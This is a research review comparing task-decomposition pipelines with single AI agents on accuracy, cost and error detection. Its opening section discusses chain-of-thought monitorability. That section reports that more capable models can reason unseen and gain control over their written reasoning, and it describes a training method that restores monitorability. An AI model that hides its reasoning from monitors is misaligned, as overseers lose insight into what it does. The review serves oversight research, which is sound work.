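| Some changes in architecture | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Training on data written by models | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that predicts better has probably learned to work out more before each token. Wang, Low and colleagues call both proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can control its text may have no reason to do so. The researchers still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they get more intelligent.

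The study supports Korbak's view that general progress lowers monitorability. It also makes architecture harder to dismiss as a cause, though it doesn't establish how much looping contributed to Astra's decline. The reinforcement learning result differs from OpenAI's March finding that additional training after pretraining made models worse at controlling their reasoning. Because the finding reversed within eight months, it is a weak basis for predicting the next generation.

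The link with perplexity is worrying because perplexity has started to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the rate may differ for other kinds of text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and asked all leading companies to publish figures for both. Other things improved along with perplexity in successive models, so the correlation alone can't isolate its effect, but OpenAI's study also supports the link.

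The trend appears in UK AISI's pre-release tests of leading models as well as in one company's reports. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) summarises these tests and reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Training may be able to reverse part of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The reward needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning hadn't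 been degraded. But the method doesn't change how much a model can compute before it writes.

A pipeline designer can limit unseen reasoning directly by using a weaker model as the worker. Making a step smaller doesn't reduce what a strong model can compute while doing it, although withholding the rest of the problem gives it less to reason about. A small model can be enough for simple steps, as it was in the million-step run. Steps that need a stronger model leave more room for unseen reasoning, so independent checks of the results matter most there.

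## What does decomposition cost in accuracy, money and time?

A pipeline of small steps has to compete with a strong model given the whole task at once. In 2023, Reppert and colleagues thought pipelines were ahead, because models were still too weak to do complex tasks in a single call. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush" process supervision on performance unless tools improved. But they also predicted that pipelines would become easier to build as models got better at single steps, and that the work of splitting and debugging would eventually be automated.

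### What happened to the forecast

The pessimistic part of the prediction has largely come true. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned to work through long problems mainly from rewards for correct final answers. Agents built on such models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute more before each token, which adds no readable steps.

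*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) examined logs of 7,244 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The agent handed work to a second agent in only 7.8% of the sessions, and no second agent delegated further. Agents that delegated usually did so early in the session. They were, if anything, slightly less likely to delegate when their context was fuller.

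These agents leave readable records when they edit files, call tools and run tests. But a single model chooses the steps and sees everything, and it doesn't have to wait for a checker before continuing.

The hopeful part of the forecast was partly right. Models can now split problems by themselves, as recursive language models do, but splits that people design still tend to work better. Since 2023, programmers have also gained several frameworks for building and tuning pipelines, so a lack of tools can't fully explain why single agents overtook pipelines.

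### Why one agent should do at least as well

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a simple argument from information theory. Whatever the workers in a pipeline tell each other comes from material that a single agent could have in its context. Messages can lose information about the right answer but can't add any:

```
I(answer ; messages) ≤ I(answer ; full context)
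```

A single agent could always write the same messages to itself and ignore everything else, so in principle it never has to do worse.

The argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of its context. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, point out that the order reversed in the same paper's experiments when the context was heavily corrupted. Whether to split a task therefore depends on how much is lost between workers and how much worse a model performs when its context is full, and researchers can measure both.

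### What each tier loses

Rong He's model covers the first quantity. A task needs N findings, such as facts looked up or test results, and the question is how many of them reach the final answer. One agent can read all N findings itself. Alternatively, agents can form a tree with k tiers, in which each agent reads the output of b others and passes a summary up, so that N = b^k. The agent at the top, called the root, writes the answer. An item that competes with b − 1 others for a place in the summary survives with probability

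```
r(b) = C · b^(−δ)
```

C is the chance that an item survives when it has no competition, and δ measures how quickly that chance falls as the context gets more crowded. Each extra tier also needs a brief that tells the agents below what to do, and μ is the chance that a brief leads to the work its author wanted. The expected number of findings in the answer, called the yield, is then

```
Y = C^k · μ^(k−1) · N^(1−δ)
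```

The last factor doesn't contain k, so smaller contexts recover nothing. With two tiers, each agent reads only √N items, but a finding has to be kept in two summaries. The two crowding penalties multiply to (√N)^(−δ) · (√N)^(−δ) = N^(−δ), the same penalty as for a single agent that reads all N items. Each added tier also multiplies the yield by C · μ.

From logs of real agents, Rong He estimated C = 0.571, μ = 0.939 and δ = 0.34. C · μ is then 0.536, so two tiers keep about 54% of what one agent keeps, and three tiers keep 29%. For 100 findings, the formulas give:

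| Tiers | Findings that reach the answer | Items the root reads | Chance that no item is wrong, if 2% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 100 | 13% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 10 | 82% |
| 3 | 3.4 | about 5 | 91% |

The last two columns show the "integrity" in the paper's title. Other agents' contexts disappear when they finish, but the root's lasts for the whole task, so an error that gets into it stays there. When Rong He combined yield and integrity, the best number of tiers was two for 100 findings and only four for a million.

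### How far to trust the 54%

The figure is a prediction. Rong He ran no agents, and the study doesn't compare one tier with two on the same task. The three constants come from existing logs, and each is a proxy for something the logs don't record directly.

C is the weakest. It comes from 550 occasions when a research agent's web search returned exactly one result. In 57.1% of them, the agent's next turn mentioned the result's address or distinctive words from its title. A result that the agent read and sensibly ignored therefore counts as lost. The measurement also covers one agent's next turn, not a summary written for another agent. If many of the unmentioned results were irrelevant, the formula overstates how much a second tier would lose. Findings that have passed one test of relevance should be more likely to pass the next, but the formula applies the same loss rate again.

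The estimate of δ is better supported. Across 600 research sessions, three methods gave values between 0.34 and 0.40, and the pattern held when Rong He compared only links that arrived when the agent had similar opportunities left to use them. But this estimate too measures whether the agent ever used a link, not whether it retained what it had read. The value of μ comes almost entirely from traces of one multi-agent framework. It also treats work based on a misunderstood brief as worthless, so the true loss is probably smaller.

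Rong He acknowledges most of these limits and published scripts that recompute every figure. But one researcher chose all the proxies, and two early counting programs had errors that would have dominated the estimate of μ if they had gone unnoticed. The 54% is best read as a rough guide to agents that pass loose summaries. It doesn't apply to tasks like the million-step puzzle, where the whole state fits in the message.

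A separate problem with the integrity column is the assumption that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. That would be true only if no errors passed from the summarizing agent's context into its summary.

### When a full context costs more than a handoff

In Rong He's model, a crowded context affects which findings survive but not how well the agent reasons about them. Anchan and Sen also include the effect on reasoning. They call the extra failures caused by a growing context the "attention tax" and the failures caused by information missing from a note the "handoff tax". Splitting a task reduces failures when the attention tax it avoids is larger than the handoff tax it adds.

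They tested this with the small open model gpt-oss-20b, which had to keep a running balance through a ledger. Some transactions referred only by number to one several steps earlier, so the model had to find the amount in its context or in a note. The single agent worked in one conversation that grew by about 400 tokens per transaction. The pipeline started a fresh conversation every five transactions, with a note giving the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Each figure covers 100 ledgers:

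| Transactions | Right final balance, one agent | Right final balance, pipeline | Tokens written, one agent | Tokens written, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

The single agent got 2.7% of transactions wrong when its context held under 2,000 tokens, and 71% when it held more than 36,000. It also reread its whole context at every step, so on the longest ledgers it processed 2.0 million input tokens, compared with 0.2 million for the pipeline.

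Using the single agent's failure rates and a separate test of handoffs, Anchan and Sen predicted that splitting would begin to win at about 10 transactions. All their ledgers were longer than that, so the experiment confirms which side wins but not where the advantage changes hands. They also derived how many steps each worker should do before handing over:

```
m ≈ √(2h / (λ · q))
```

In this formula, h is the handoff tax, q is the number of tokens each step adds, and λ is the rise in a step's failure rate per token of context. The model measures failure as the negative logarithm of the success rate, so that failures add up over steps. With h = 0.036, λ = 0.000008 and q = 398, m is 4.8, close to the five steps they had already chosen. But the estimate of h is very uncertain, and its margin of error includes zero.

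The attention tax also depends on what fills the context. In a pilot with the same model, irrelevant text barely affected arithmetic. The error rate was 5.5% with almost no extra text and 6% with 63,000 tokens of it. At that length, though, the model left out the required answer line in a quarter of its replies. The ledger was harder because each step depended on earlier ones. The attention tax would probably be smaller for a stronger model, and Anchan and Sen expect single agents to remain the better choice for longer tasks as models improve.

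### One tax decision, split five ways

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* varied only how the work was divided, keeping the model, tools and checks the same. Each decision about value-added tax had five parts: classify the goods, find the jurisdiction, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the supplier or the customer owes the tax. The work was done either by an ordinary single agent or by one to five workers under a controller written in code. Each arrangement handled 40 invented cases five times. In a separate run, the researcher replaced one of the five results with a wrong one in the correct format.

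| Arrangement | Right answers | Right answers with a planted error | Tokens per case | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no controller | 75.5% | 56.0% | 11,899 | 11.8 s |
| One worker | 72.0% | 40.5% | 11,317 | 12.1 s |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 34.5% | 14,590 | 15.8 s |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 34.5% | 13,591 | 16.7 s |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 31.0% | 15,845 | 18.4 s |

A moderate split looks best on ordinary cases, but none of the four preplanned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Longer prompts could also explain part of the lead. A single agent with a longer prompt, using 13,230 tokens per case, scored 76.5%, which is 6.5 points below two workers, with a margin of error from 16.5 points below to 2.5 above.

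The planted error reversed the ranking. The single agent's result makes it look better than it should, because the error was inserted after it had written its whole answer. The comparison among the controlled arrangements is fair, and the one with a single worker lost 31.5 points while those that split the work lost between 46 and 48.5. Later workers treated any record that had passed its format check as true. This counts against the half of Rong He's argument that concerns integrity, because a root that reads fewer items gains little if those items contain errors from the workers below.

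The study's highest accuracy was an unintended effect of its design. When the researcher forced the single controlled worker to time out, the worker restarted the entire task, and its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 88.0% with about 2.9 times the usual number of tokens. Redoing the whole task until a version passes the checks may be a strong alternative to splitting it, although the study wasn't designed to test this.

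### When explicit programs win

Some pipelines have clearly beaten direct use of the same model. In *Forethought*, Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) built one for agents that carry out requests by calling software tools. Five small models, each trained for one narrow job, break up the request, put the tasks in order, check prerequisites and match tasks to tools. Ordinary code connects them. Each step's output must satisfy a contract, such as "this value appears in the source text", and a violation triggers a retry or a fallback. A general model then reads the record and writes the final response.

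Average scores on six tests rose for all five general models that the researchers tried both ways, by a median of 32%:

| General model | Directly | With Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34.9 | 72.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.2 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.7 | 72.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.2 | 75.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.3 | 76.8 |

Models that scored higher without Forethought gained less from it. Forethought brought cheap models level with Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger and more expensive model that scored 76.7 without it. Bhat and colleagues didn't report a score for Opus with Forethought, so they haven't shown that the pipeline can improve the expensive model.

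Splitting alone did not produce these gains. On three of the tests, gpt-oss-120b averaged 59.3 when answering directly, 39.1 with the same steps chained together without contracts, and 77.7 with the full system. Haiku averaged 63.1, 66.4 and 82.4. With unchecked steps, gpt-oss-120b, the weaker model, had more places to fail, and its errors passed undetected into later steps. Most of these scores come from single runs. The comparison is also unequal because the pipeline could use five extra trained models.

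*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes DOLORES, an agent that writes a short program for each task. The program mixes ordinary code, single model calls and calls to DOLORES itself on smaller problems. The paper compares it with four other agents, including some that reason and act in one growing context. Across three open models and four hard tests, DOLORES beat the best of the four in 11 of 12 cases, by 24.8% on average. With Qwen3-32B, it scored 0.37 on questions that need long chains of facts, against 0.25 for the best of the others.

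DOLORES used 12.9 times as many tokens on average. To see whether the extra tokens explained the gain, the researchers ran the strongest competing method on each test with a similar number of tokens, with voting over repeated attempts. This changed its scores by at most 0.024, so how DOLORES used its tokens evidently mattered. But the models were fairly small and the absolute scores low. The gain also depended on five to ten human-written examples of good splits for each test. Scores fell by 70% on average without these examples, and slightly further when written principles for splitting replaced them.

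*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) shows the same dependence on human design with a stronger model. The task was to work out the results of investors' transactions from long price tables. As a baseline, GPT-5 took the most common of several answers and got 57.0% right. It got 96.5% right with a split designed by experts, which gave each investor separate workers and used code to set the order of work. According to Anchan and Sen, the expert version cost $555 and the baseline $478. Frameworks that design the split automatically gained 6.6 points at most, and those with significant gains cost 1.9 to 5 times as much as the baseline. The expert split hardly helped GPT-4o, which kept making mistakes in the individual steps. The researchers built the task to need planning and tracking of state, so the results show what a good split can achieve in favourable conditions.

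### Tokens, delay and design work

Decomposition can raise or lower the number of tokens used. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 attempted 398 proof challenges from research-level theoretical computer science. With an equal number of calls, a version that split the problems and searched over the splits solved 19.3% in one run, against 15.1% for a version that didn't split them. The splitting version used 27.4 million input tokens per challenge instead of 12.1 million, and 3.9 million output tokens instead of 1.0 million. Two runs without splitting would use fewer tokens than one run with splitting, and together would probably solve more than 15.1%, so extra computation may explain some of the difference.

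Splitting saves tokens when it spares an agent from rereading a long context. If an agent never cleared its context, its cost would grow with the square of the number of findings, N. Coding agents summarise as they go, and in Rong He's logs their cost grew roughly as N^1.39. For the same money, two tiers deliver more findings than one agent only above about 403 findings, and typical sessions involved 22 to 40 tool results. That threshold depends on the doubtful estimate of how much each tier loses, and could be much lower if summaries lose less.

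A pipeline can also use a cheaper model for some of the work. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) tried this in the board game Risk, with Gemini 3.1 Pro making the plans and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash carrying them out. The pair won 8 of 15 games and cost $2.80. Pro alone won 4 and cost $6.28, while Flash alone won 3 and cost $2.08. Fifteen games are too few to rank the players, but the pair cost less than half as much as Pro alone.

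Delay depends on whether steps can run in parallel. Most steps in the VAT study had to wait for earlier ones, so the median time rose from about 12 seconds to 18. A pipeline that asks the same question about a thousand documents in parallel could finish sooner than one agent that reads them in turn.

The main drawback of decomposition may be how much of people's time it takes. Bhat and colleagues worked through 300 scenarios by hand to design Forethought, then trained its five models on 16,502 examples. They have not yet tested it on unfamiliar tools, and they report no figures for tokens or delay. In the VAT study, the first specification did not pass the invoice amounts to the worker that calculated the tax. That worker received them only if another worker happened to repeat them, so one arrangement failed on every case that needed an amount. The researcher then found the fault and reran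 the main experiment.

Designers who switch to a stronger model may also keep paying for steps it no longer needs. *SCOPE* (2026) turns a written policy into a program of small questions with fixed answers, and weaker models need programs with more questions. *WybeCoder* (2026) found large differences even among leading models when they had to write software with a proof that it was correct. Splitting the proof into subgoals helped Gemini 3, while GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models did better working straight through.

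### Which tasks repay the split

Splitting is most worthwhile on long tasks with a known structure, where each worker needs little of the material and can pass on everything the next one needs. The price tables and the ledger were tasks of this kind. The million-step puzzle is the extreme case. Its state was so compact that, even with a vote on every step, the total cost grew only slightly faster than the number of steps. Cheap, reliable checks make splitting more worthwhile because they stop errors from spreading. Repetition also helps, since a company that makes the same tax decision thousands of times can spread the design work over all of them.

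Decomposition is a poor trade when the whole task fits easily in a strong model's context, or when the answer depends on many loosely related findings that a summary might drop. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, whose questions were short enough for one context, factored decomposition lowered accuracy by about four points. A hospital or a court might still accept such a loss if people could then find the remaining errors much more easily, but accuracy scores don't measure whether they could.

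### Accuracy and verifiability together

No published study appears to have compared a pipeline with a single agent on current leading models and measured both accuracy and how reliably someone can find the errors in each system's record. Anthropic's 2023 experiment measured accuracy and faithfulness, but on a model now long out of date. *WybeCoder* requires a proof from both kinds of system and notes that progress is easier to interpret when the work is split into subgoals, but this is an observation, not a measurement of what readers can find.

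In *From Atomic to Agentic*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models separately on planning a solution, carrying out single steps and finding errors in worked solutions. Models with similar overall accuracy could differ widely in these abilities, so final scores are a poor substitute for testing each one. Even the commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, told right solutions from wrong ones less than 65% of the time. But the study didn't test how pipelines compare with single agents.

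The VAT study comes closest, because every arrangement, including the single agent without a controller, had to produce the same structured record. In each arrangement, at least 98.5% of the records passed all the automatic checks, although between 17% and 28% of the answers were wrong. The checks were therefore almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones, however the work was split. The study also used a cheaper model and had no people look for the errors.

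A direct test would give a pipeline and a single agent the same tasks and budget, plant errors in both records, and time reviewers as they looked for the errors. The single agent should also write out its intermediate results in the same format as the pipeline. Otherwise the test couldn't separate the benefit of splitting the work from the benefit of writing down the results.
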